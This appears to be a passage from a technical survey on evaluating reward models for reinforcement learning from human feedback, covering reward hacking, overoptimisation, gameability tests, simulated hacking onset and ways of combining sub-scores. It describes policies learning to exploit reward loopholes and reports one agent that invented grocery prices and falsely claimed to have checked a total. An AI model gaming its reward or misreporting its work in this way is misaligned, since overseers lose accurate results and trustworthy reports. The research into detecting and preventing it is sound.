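Generative reward models write out reasons for their verdicts, so those reasons can be checked too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within a percentage point of each other. They then used each one to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

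The two reward models differed more in their reasons. In one example, a user whose presentation went badly asks for support. A reward model correctly prefers the kinder answer, but explains that it has a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, writes a reference explanation for each pair, using the correct label or, where available, the reviews that people wrote.
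2. It identifies the points in the reference that decide the comparison, and checks whether the reward model's explanation mentions them.
3. The spurious correctness rate is the share of correct verdicts whose explanation fails this check.

A stricter measure, the fidelity score, counts a verdict as correct only if the reasons also pass. It equals accuracy multiplied by one minus the spurious correctness rate.

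| Benchmark | Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preferences | RRM-32B | 65.1% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 36.9% | 41.1% |

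The reward model that trained the better policy therefore scores higher on fidelity, while accuracy doesn't separate the two. Lai and colleagues report that fidelity strongly predicts training results, beyond what accuracy predicts. Comparing two reward models isn't enough to establish this, because they differ in other ways too. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy, so the origin effect that Malik and colleagues found could also explain its success.

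A second experiment is more convincing. The team further trained two versions of Qwen3-14B as reward models, rewarding the first for correct verdicts and the second only when both the verdict and the reasons were correct. On HelpSteer3, their accuracy was similar, at 75.5% and 76.3%, but spurious correctness was 46.9% for the first and 29.2% for the second. The original Qwen3-14B had a rate of 40.0%, so training for accurate verdicts had made the reasons worse. The team also reports that training reward models on reasons led to consistently better policies.

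The check may favour reward models that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. Gemini 3 Pro's own spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 was 1.7%, the lowest of all the models tested. A written explanation may also not reflect what determined the verdict, so a reward model could learn to give better reasons while still judging responses by their bullet points.

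### Measures read during training

Tests before training predict the result imperfectly, so developers can also look for signs of overoptimisation during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* with rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria. They trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, grade the policy's answers on a separate benchmark.

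The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge accepts eight, the stronger judge accepts five, and four criteria are accepted by both. The gap is 30 percentage points and the overclaim fraction is 40%. The gap is smaller because the one criterion that only the stronger judge accepts offsets one of the four that only the training judge accepts.

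In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The warning sign is one judge's score falling while the other's rises, because a constant difference in strictness can't cause that. The size of the gap at any one moment means little, since one judge may be stricter. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, even the divergence isn't proof, because the stronger judge's errors could change as the policy's style changes.

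Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any particular one. Like training on discretised rewards, it changes only how the verdicts become a reward. These are the 8-billion-parameter results, with all columns except the peak averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Run | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Proxy-gold gap | Overclaim fraction | Training reward |
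|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

The training reward is practically the same with and without dropout, so a developer who watched only that number would miss the difference. The peaks are also close, and most of the benefit appears after the peak, so a developer who compared only the best checkpoints would miss most of it.

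The gap doesn't always rank runs correctly. For the medical policy with 4 billion parameters, dropping about 30% of the criteria gave a smaller gap than dropping half (43.2 vs. 44.4), but also a lower gold score (23.9 vs. 26.2).

A stronger judge helps only if it scores answers on the right criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical policies that improved on one set of criteria and got much worse on another, with the same judge scoring both. The coverage score uses detailed criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench, and these resemble the criteria in the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that doctors wrote about the main decision, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted sum of criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

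The trained policy wrote answers four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. In another case, the advice to call the emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters. Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the whole problem. Two judges that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but both preferred the trained policy in writing and dialogue.

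To test the reward before training, the researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer raised it by about one point, which is a rough estimate of the noise. The last column shows their alternative reward, which sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a specified failure.

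| Edit | Change in the weighted sum | Change in the grouped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

An answer could lose its most important advice, add the name of an irrelevant item, and still earn a higher weighted sum. Training with the grouped reward gave a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8. Both scores were better than with the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a gameability test that predicts a training result. However, the researchers chose the edits to imitate what trained policies do, so the test helps explain a known failure but is weaker evidence that such a test could have found an unknown one.

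### Why early scores don't determine when hacking starts

A gameability test can show that an exploit earns reward, but when a policy will adopt it is a separate question. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this question in programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. The rewards came from automatic checks rather than a learned reward model, so the team could detect every instance of a known exploit. They did 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited a loophole.

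The initial hacking rate didn't determine the onset. Some policies that cheated more often before training took much longer to reach 50% than others that rarely cheated. With the same starting policy, the onset changed with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

The policy gradient formula suggests one reason. Suppose a policy exploits a loophole 1% of the time, and both the exploit and a correct solution earn a reward of 1. If the policy also solves 5% of the problems correctly, its average reward is 0.06, and the gradient on the exploit's logit is 0.01 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.0094. If it solves 90% correctly, the average reward is 0.91 and the gradient is 0.0009. The gradient towards the exploit is therefore about ten times as large on the hard problems, even though the initial hacking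 rate is the same.

The exploit is also more likely to turn up in training when more answers are sampled. If 1% of answers contain the exploit, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Deng and colleagues found that exploitation began earlier with larger groups, and also when prompts were ordered from easy to hard.

SimHack is their simulator of this process. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. It simulates a training run by repeatedly drawing answers from these probabilities and updating the probabilities using patterns learned from real runs. The team fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the onset for eight unseen set-ups of the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and its predicted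 order of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

For learned reward models, this limits what a gameability score can predict before training. A high score is a good reason to repair the reward model or watch for a particular exploit. But the score doesn't account for how often the policy tries the exploit, how much reward honest answers get, or how the developer samples and orders the prompts. Even if the starting policy rarely uses the exploit, the trained policy may use it often, because training can amplify rare behaviour. Short runs with a small policy may better predict the timing of exploitation, but SimHack needs a detector that recognises the exploit, and developers rarely have one for flaws they haven't found.

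### How comparable the experiments are

| Study | Policy | Optimisation method | Reward models compared | Gold measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3, 1.2B and 6B | Best-of-n, PPO | Sizes from 3M to 3B | 6B reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Best-of-n, reweighting | Three sizes, 0.6B to 4B | 70B reward model |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | Best-of-n, PPO | 10 | Each of the 10 in turn |
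| Kim and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Best-of-n, PPO | 14 | Correct answers; a reward model |
| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3, 8B | Best-of-n, PPO | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Benchmark scores |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 2 in the main comparison | Benchmark scores |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | GRPO | 1 judge, with and without dropout | Stronger judge |
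| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | GRPO | 1 judge, several ways of combining criteria | Doctors' criteria |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B and 4B | Reinforcement learning | None; automatic checks | Detector of known exploits |

In the studies by Wen and Malik, benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. This fits how the methods work, because best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy can already write, whereas PPO changes the policy and therefore the answers that the reward model must judge. The two GRPO studies show how overoptimisation develops, but each uses a single judge, so they can't show whether a benchmark would have picked the best reward model.

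The PPO correlations are imprecise. With 14 reward models and an r² of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.95. Wen and colleagues have 90 combinations, but these come from only ten reward models and aren't independent.

The choice of gold measure can matter more than any of this. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained 5.5 points on coverage but lost 28 on appropriateness. Correctness in maths is the most reliable gold measure, but it doesn't cover tone, clarity or safety. A gold reward model covers more, but it can share the proxy's faults, which makes overoptimisation look milder than it is.

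None of the policies has more than 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that the peak came at about the same KL divergence for two policy sizes, and SimHack's predictions carried over from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Both results suggest that small experiments can inform larger ones, but the policies were all far smaller than the leading commercial models.

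## One overall score or separate sub-scores

A developer who runs several of these tests gets several scores for each reward model but usually has to pick one model for training. Averaging the scores is the simplest way to choose, but a high score on one property can then hide a serious weakness in another.

### Two reward models with the same average

Suppose a developer scores two reward models on three properties, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Resistance to gaming is the share of exploit attempts that fail.

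| | Discrimination | Resistance to gaming | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Model A ranks ordinary answers very well, but 60% of exploit attempts succeed against it. Model B is mediocre at everything. Both average 0.75, and the choice between them depends on the rule:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
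| Half the weight on discrimination | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Half the weight on resistance to gaming | 0.66 | 0.75 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |
| Floor of 0.6 on each property, then the average | Rejected | 0.75 | B |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. The same proportional drop in any score lowers the mean by the same percentage, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 has the same effect as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45.

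Model B's weighted average is 0.75 whatever the weights. If resistance to gaming has weight w and the other two properties share the rest equally, model A's average is 0.925 − 0.525w, so model A scores higher when w is below one third. The right weight depends on how the developer will use the scores. Model A may be the better choice for best-of-4, which gives a policy few chances to produce an exploit. A long reinforcement learning run gives it many more chances, which favours model B.

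The other rules have faults too. The minimum ignores everything except the weakest score, so it ranks a model with 0.76 on all three properties above one with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75. A floor treats 0.59 and 0.61 very differently, although the difference may be due to chance.

Floors are still useful. A reward model that gives every answer the same score gets 1 for stability and 1 for resistance to gaming. If ties count as half correct, it gets 0.5 for discrimination, so the floor of 0.6 rules it out. Without the floor, it would rank above models A and B, because its average of 0.83 and geometric mean of 0.79 are both higher than theirs.

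All these rules also assume that the three scales are comparable. A stronger attack would lower the score for resistance to gaming even if the reward model stayed the same. So would counting exploits by problem instead of by edit in a test like Shihab and Afrin's.

### A ranking that depends on the weights

The first RewardBench gives full weight to four categories and half weight to a fifth, which consists of older test sets. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, the paper that introduced ArmoRM, compared it with a much larger reward model built on Nemotron-4 340B:

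| | Nemotron-4 340B | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| Difficult chat | 87.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| Overall score | 89.3 | 89.0 |

Nemotron and ArmoRM have almost equal overall scores, but Nemotron scores 10 points higher on difficult chat. If all five categories had equal weight, ArmoRM would lead 87.5 to 87.1. Without the older test sets, Nemotron would lead 92.0 to 90.8.

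Using the minimum doesn't settle the ranking either, because ArmoRM ranks higher if the older test sets count and Nemotron ranks higher if they don't. A developer who wants a reward model for difficult conversations can look at the second row.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Experiments can test which way of combining scores best predicts training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts.

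The human-preference part contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes come from 6,120 people, the prompts are in more than 121 languages, and 20 language models wrote the answers.

The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, maths, science, programming and instruction following. One of four language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The team generally left out prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, partly because a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning.

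The benchmark has 12 measures:

| Part | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Accuracy | Agreement with individual votes, excluding ties |
| | Spearman and Kendall correlations | Agreement with the voters' ranking of the 20 language models |
| | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Agreement on how often each language model beats each other one |
| | Separability, confidence agreement and Brier score | Uncertainty and overconfidence when comparing language models |
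| Correctness | Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the correct answer beats the incorrect one |
| | Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones |
| | Maximum score and end score | Best result for any number of answers up to 32, and result with all 32 |
| | Error | How often the reward model misses an available correct answer |

The last three correctness measures use best-of-K, which is best-of-n under another name. If a reward model picks correct answers 70% of the time with K = 8 but only 60% with K = 32, its maximum score is at least 0.70 and its end score is 0.60. A gap between the two is a sign of overoptimisation. The error is

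$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{K=1}^{32}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(\text{selected answer}) - \max g\big)^2\Big]$$

where g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and max g is the highest value among the K answers. The squared difference is 1 only when the reward model picks an incorrect answer although a correct one was available.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

To find out which measures predict training results, the team trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Each copy used a different reward model. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and an answer at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The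 random ranks were the same for every reward model.

Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. Over six days in September 2024 they cast 12,190 votes, which the team turned into Arena Scores with a Bradley-Terry fit. The last column gives each reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's hard prompts, from Frick, Li and colleagues' own summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*:

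| Reward model | Arena Score of the policy | 95% interval | Accuracy on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% |
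| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% |

The original Llama model scored 1178, so training with the last four reward models brought no visible benefit. On Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the top and bottom policies means that voters would prefer the top one about 56% of the time.

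Accuracy on the human-preference data best predicted the Arena Scores, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relation to them. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy measures individual judgements, whereas the two correlations measure only how well a reward model ranks whole language models. Among the correctness benchmarks, maths was the most informative.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena Scores. For example, Nemotron scored slightly higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench, but its policy came out 17 points lower. But the team chose popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the result covers only a narrow range of scores. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, where the reward models varied much more in quality, the correlation was positive.

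### Low quantiles instead of averages

The team also compared ways of combining accuracy across six categories of human-preference prompts: hard, easy, instruction following, coding, maths, and "similar". They rescaled the scores in each category to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across reward models, then took a quantile of each model's six rescaled scores. The 0 quantile is the model's score in its weakest category, the 0.5 quantile is its median score, and the 1 quantile is its score in its strongest category.

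Lower quantiles predicted the Arena Scores better for nearly every measure. For accuracy, the correlation reached its peak of 0.80 at a low quantile. Frick and colleagues explain that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak.

This is an argument for looking at the weakest sub-score, but nine reward models can't establish it. The usual way to get an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r is to transform it into a quantity whose error is roughly normal:

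$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.80 and n = 9, Fisher's z is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.41, which gives a 95% interval for r of about 0.29 to 0.96. The correlation in the paper's conclusion, for its evaluations overall, is 0.77, and a difference of 0.03 is not meaningful with so few models.

The interval also doesn't account for selection. The main comparison covers seven measures in seven categories of human-preference data and five measures on five correctness benchmarks, for a total of 74 correlations. If all 74 correlations came from useless, independent measures, the largest would typically be about 0.75. The real measures overlap heavily, so the inflation is smaller, but even 12 independent useless measures would typically produce a maximum of almost 0.6. Searching over quantiles creates more chances to find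 a high value.

A few reward models can also dominate the result. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy on hard prompts and the Arena Score is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Several of the PPE researchers also helped develop Athene. The voters didn't know which policy was which, so this couldn't have biased their votes, but the evidence for the benchmark depends heavily on two related models.

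The method also measures weakness relative to the other reward models. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 60% in two categories, and the others average 70% in the first and 55% in the second. Its rescaled score is negative in the first category and positive in the second. Adding another reward model to the comparison could change which category counts as this model's weakest. A fixed minimum accuracy of 60% would not have this problem.

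### From domains to properties

The six categories are kinds of prompt, each scored by accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how to combine discrimination, resistance to gaming and stability. No study described here has compared averages, minimums and floors across those three properties and then trained policies to see which rule works best.

A low score for resistance to gaming is a stronger reason to reject a reward model than a low score in one domain. A reward model that is weak at maths may do little harm outside maths, but one that overrates confident language can affect every answer a policy produces.

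A rule that treats resistance to gaming, discrimination and stability alike doesn't account for the fact that developers can partly fix poor stability. If a generative reward model gives varying scores to the same answer, averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for compliments.

The training method also limits the comparison. In the DPO experiment, each reward model scored only answers that the original Llama model had already written. The policy couldn't find new exploits during training, so Frick and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit their experiment well. They acknowledge that PPO may lead to more overoptimisation and require different qualities in a reward model.

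### Five dimensions and a minimum for each

*AgentOmnia*, a July 2026 paper by a team at Huawei Cloud, combines a weighted sum with floors. The team trains agents with a method based on GRPO and wants a profile of each candidate reward model before training. The profile's five dimensions compare the reward model's scores with gold scores and with its own repeated scores.

The dimension for rubric reliability divides criteria into basic ones, such as correct formatting, and advanced ones, such as following a complicated procedure. It combines the accuracies a_basic and a_adv in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights this is

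$$C_{\text{Rubric}} = \frac{2}{1/a_{\text{basic}} + 1/a_{\text{adv}}}$$

Suppose a reward model judges 98% of 900 basic criteria correctly but only 50% of 100 advanced ones. Its pooled accuracy is 93.2%, but the harmonic mean of the two accuracies is 66.2%.

Ranking consistency measures whether the reward model puts the answers to a prompt in the right order. It uses Kendall's tau-b:

$$C_{\text{Rank}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\bar\tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{N_{\text{con}}-N_{\text{dis}}}{\sqrt{(N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{dis}}+T_{\text{gold}})(N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{dis}}+T_{\text{pred}})}}$$

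N_con is the number of pairs in the right order, and N_dis is the number in the wrong order. T_gold is the number of pairs tied only in the gold scores, T_pred is the number tied only in the predicted scores, and τ̄ is the average of τ over prompts. Four answers form six pairs. If one pair is in the wrong order and there are no ties, τ is 4/6 and the score for that prompt is 0.83.

Advantage direction matters because GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. FPR is the share of answers with a negative gold advantage that get a positive one from the reward model, and FNR is the reverse. With a weight λ and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

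$$C_{\text{Dir}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\text{FPR}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\text{FNR}}\right)^{-1}$$

With equal weights, an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% give 0.72.

Advantage magnitude checks whether the updates have the right size. If Â is the advantage from the reward model and A the gold one, then, again leaving out the small constant,

$$C_{\text{Mag}} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(\hat A - A)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}[A]}\right)$$

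GRPO normalizes both sets of advantages to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within each group, so the formula reduces to 2ρ − 1, where ρ is their average correlation, or to 0 when ρ is below 0.5. A moderate correlation of 0.6 gives a score of only 0.2.

Finally, scoring consistency is one minus four times the average variance of repeated scores for the same answer:

$$C_{\text{Con}} = 1 - 4\,\operatorname{mean}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{repeats}}(\hat R)\big]$$

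The factor of four is there because a score between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 1/4. This makes the measure lenient. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the measure is still 0.96. But if the true scores of the answers in a group have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the noise is twice as large as the signal, and GRPO magnifies both.

The overall score is a weighted sum of the five, and each must also exceed its own minimum:

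$$C_{\text{RM}} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j C_j$$

Minimum scores for each dimension keep a strong result on one from hiding a critical failure on another. The minimums need to differ because random output scores differently on each dimension. A reward model that returned a random number between 0 and 1 every time would score about 0.5 for ranking and direction, 0 for magnitude, and 0.67 for consistency. A common minimum of 0.6 would therefore pass this model on consistency, while requiring a correlation of at least 0.8 on magnitude.

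The description of the rule gives no values for the weights or minimums. The paper's experiments test the trained agent and don't compare this rule with a plain average, a minimum or any other way of choosing a reward model. The rule is a reasonable proposal, but there is no direct evidence that using it leads to a better choice of reward model.

None of the five dimensions measures resistance to gaming. The team checks for reward hacking separately by examining suspicious high-scoring attempts during training. In one case, an agent planning purchases made up prices for groceries that weren't on the list and claimed to have checked the total. A reward model could therefore meet all five minimums before training and still have a weakness that appears only during training.

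### How noisy sub-scores are

A set of sub-scores often doesn't identify a single best model, whereas an aggregate puts all the candidates in order. An aggregate is also less noisy than its parts. If a reward model succeeds on a share p of n independent test items, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a reward model's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.3 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.4 with 1,000, which gives 95% intervals of about ±8.5 and ±2.7 points. Averaging three independent sub-scores with 100 pairs each reduces the standard error to 2.5 points.

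RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts for precise instruction following, so QRM-Gemma-2-27B's score of 37.2% has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger when several test pairs share a prompt, because their results aren't independent.

This noise affects floors and minimums more than averages. Suppose a reward model's true score on a property is 0.65 and the floor is 0.6. With 100 test items, its measured score has about a 12% chance of falling below the floor. If all three of its properties have a true score of 0.65, it has about a one in three chance of failing at least one. With 1,000 items per property, that chance drops below 1%.

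The minimum is also biased downwards, because it tends to select a sub-score that sampling error has lowered. If model B's three true scores are all 0.75 and each test has 100 items, its measured minimum averages about 0.71. With ten such sub-scores, it would average about 0.68. Reporting more properties therefore makes the same reward model look worse. Reward Auditor addresses a related problem by controlling false discoveries.

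An average of the sub-scores can be more precise without being more useful. With 100 exploit attempts, the 95% interval for model A's resistance to gaming runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. That is too wide for a detailed ranking but narrow enough to show that the model's resistance is below 0.6. Averaging this score with two others would reduce the noise, but the developer could no longer tell that resistance to gaming is low.

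### Choosing without a single average

Floors are fairer when scores are reported with intervals. A developer can reject a reward model if its whole interval is below the floor, accept it if the whole interval is above, and run more tests otherwise. With 100 items, model B's intervals run from about 0.67 to 0.83, so it passes on every property, while model A fails on resistance to gaming.

A Pareto comparison avoids weights. One reward model dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The developer can discard any model that another one dominates. Neither model A nor B dominates the other, but a third model with scores of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.85 would be worse than A on all three properties.

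Comparing models by dominance works best with few properties. If the properties were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on every property 25% of the time with three properties, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. Small differences can also be due to chance, so claims of dominance need confidence intervals too.

A developer can combine these methods with an average by rejecting models that score clearly below a floor, discarding those that another model dominates, and ranking the rest by an average weighted for the intended use. Publishing the sub-scores lets other developers apply different weights and see failures like those hidden by RewardHackBench averages.

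Evaluators who use sub-scores still have to decide how to combine the parts of each one. For example, clustering improved GRM's scores on the Ties prompts under one way of averaging but not the other.

### Whether sub-scores measure what their names say

All these rules are useful only if a sub-score measures the property in its name. ArmoRM's sub-scores, for example, don't evaluate the reward model itself. ArmoRM gives each answer 19 ratings, with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them into a reward. Its safety rating applies to an answer, whereas a benchmark's safety score applies to the reward model.

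Wang and colleagues built it in two steps. They used human-readable ratings from eight datasets to train the 19 outputs. They then trained a small network to choose weights from the prompt, so that safety can count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer. If g_i(x) is the weight for prompt x and r_i′ is an adjusted rating, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y)$$

The ratings need adjusting because most of them are highly correlated with verbosity. An output named "helpfulness" may therefore partly measure length. If several outputs share this bias, averaging them counts length several times. To correct this, the team subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each output:

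$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They choose λ_i so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.6 for helpfulness, so the adjusted rating is helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity. A long answer with a helpfulness of 4.0 and a verbosity of 3 gets 2.2, while a short answer with a helpfulness of 3.5 and a verbosity of 1 gets 2.9. The short answer now ranks higher, which is right if the long one was padded but wrong if its extra detail was useful. A correlation of zero across UltraFeedback can also hide a preference for long answers on some prompts and short ones on others.

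Wang and colleagues argue that labelled ratings let people find and correct such biases. But their experiments evaluate only the combined reward, on RewardBench. Good results on that benchmark don't show that each output measures the quality it is named after, because the network that sets the weights can compensate for poor outputs.

Ordinary preference pairs can't settle this either, since the preferred answer is often more helpful, more accurate and clearer at once. A better test would use pairs that people rated very differently on one property and almost equally on the others. The sub-score named after that property should then predict the ratings better than the other sub-scores do.

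Diagnostic sub-scores need the same scrutiny. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, judges answers by length. On hard prompts it agreed with 59.8% of human votes, more than Nemotron, OffsetBias or the Skywork model based on Gemma, but it averaged only 46% on the correctness data. A reward model can therefore get a respectable score for agreement with human preferences by favouring long answers. When the team adjusted the Arena Scores for style, the human-preference measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before.

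"Agreement with human preferences" can also refer to either matching individual votes or ranking language models as voters do, and a reward model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Of the nine reward models in the training experiment, the Skywork model based on Gemma matched individual votes on hard prompts least often (56.6% accuracy), but its ranking of the 20 language models had the highest Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking (95.5%).

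### Lessons from text metrics

Researchers who evaluate machine translation and summaries have dealt with these problems for longer. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that their field and reward modelling rarely learn from each other, although both build models that score text. Translation researchers distinguish segment-level tests, which check judgements of individual outputs, from system-level tests, which check rankings of whole systems. Results on one don't always predict results on the other. In PPE, for example, accuracy predicted training results, but rank correlations across language models didn't.

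Gehrmann also wants benchmarks to report calibration, which is whether the size of a score or margin means what it should. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives 95% confidence to each of 100 preferences but only 75 are correct, the reward model is overconfident. A model that gives each preference 75% confidence and also gets 75 right has the same accuracy, but the overconfident model's margins are much too large. Such margins can distort any training method that uses the size of the scores.

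The paper describes RewardBench 2 as closer to a system-level test, which is debatable because the benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers to one prompt. The criticism that RewardBench 2 doesn't measure calibration doesn't depend on that classification.

One of the paper's own experiments shows why domain scores are useful. CometKiwi is a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters. Gehrmann compared it with two much larger language models on difficult pairs of translations:

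| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 61.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 71.5 |
| CometKiwi | 59.0 | 68.0 | 59.0 | 86.0 | 68.0 |

CometKiwi has the lowest average but is the best of the three at judging translations into Chinese, and nearly the best for translations into German. A developer training a model to translate English into Chinese would pick a worse reward model by looking only at the average.

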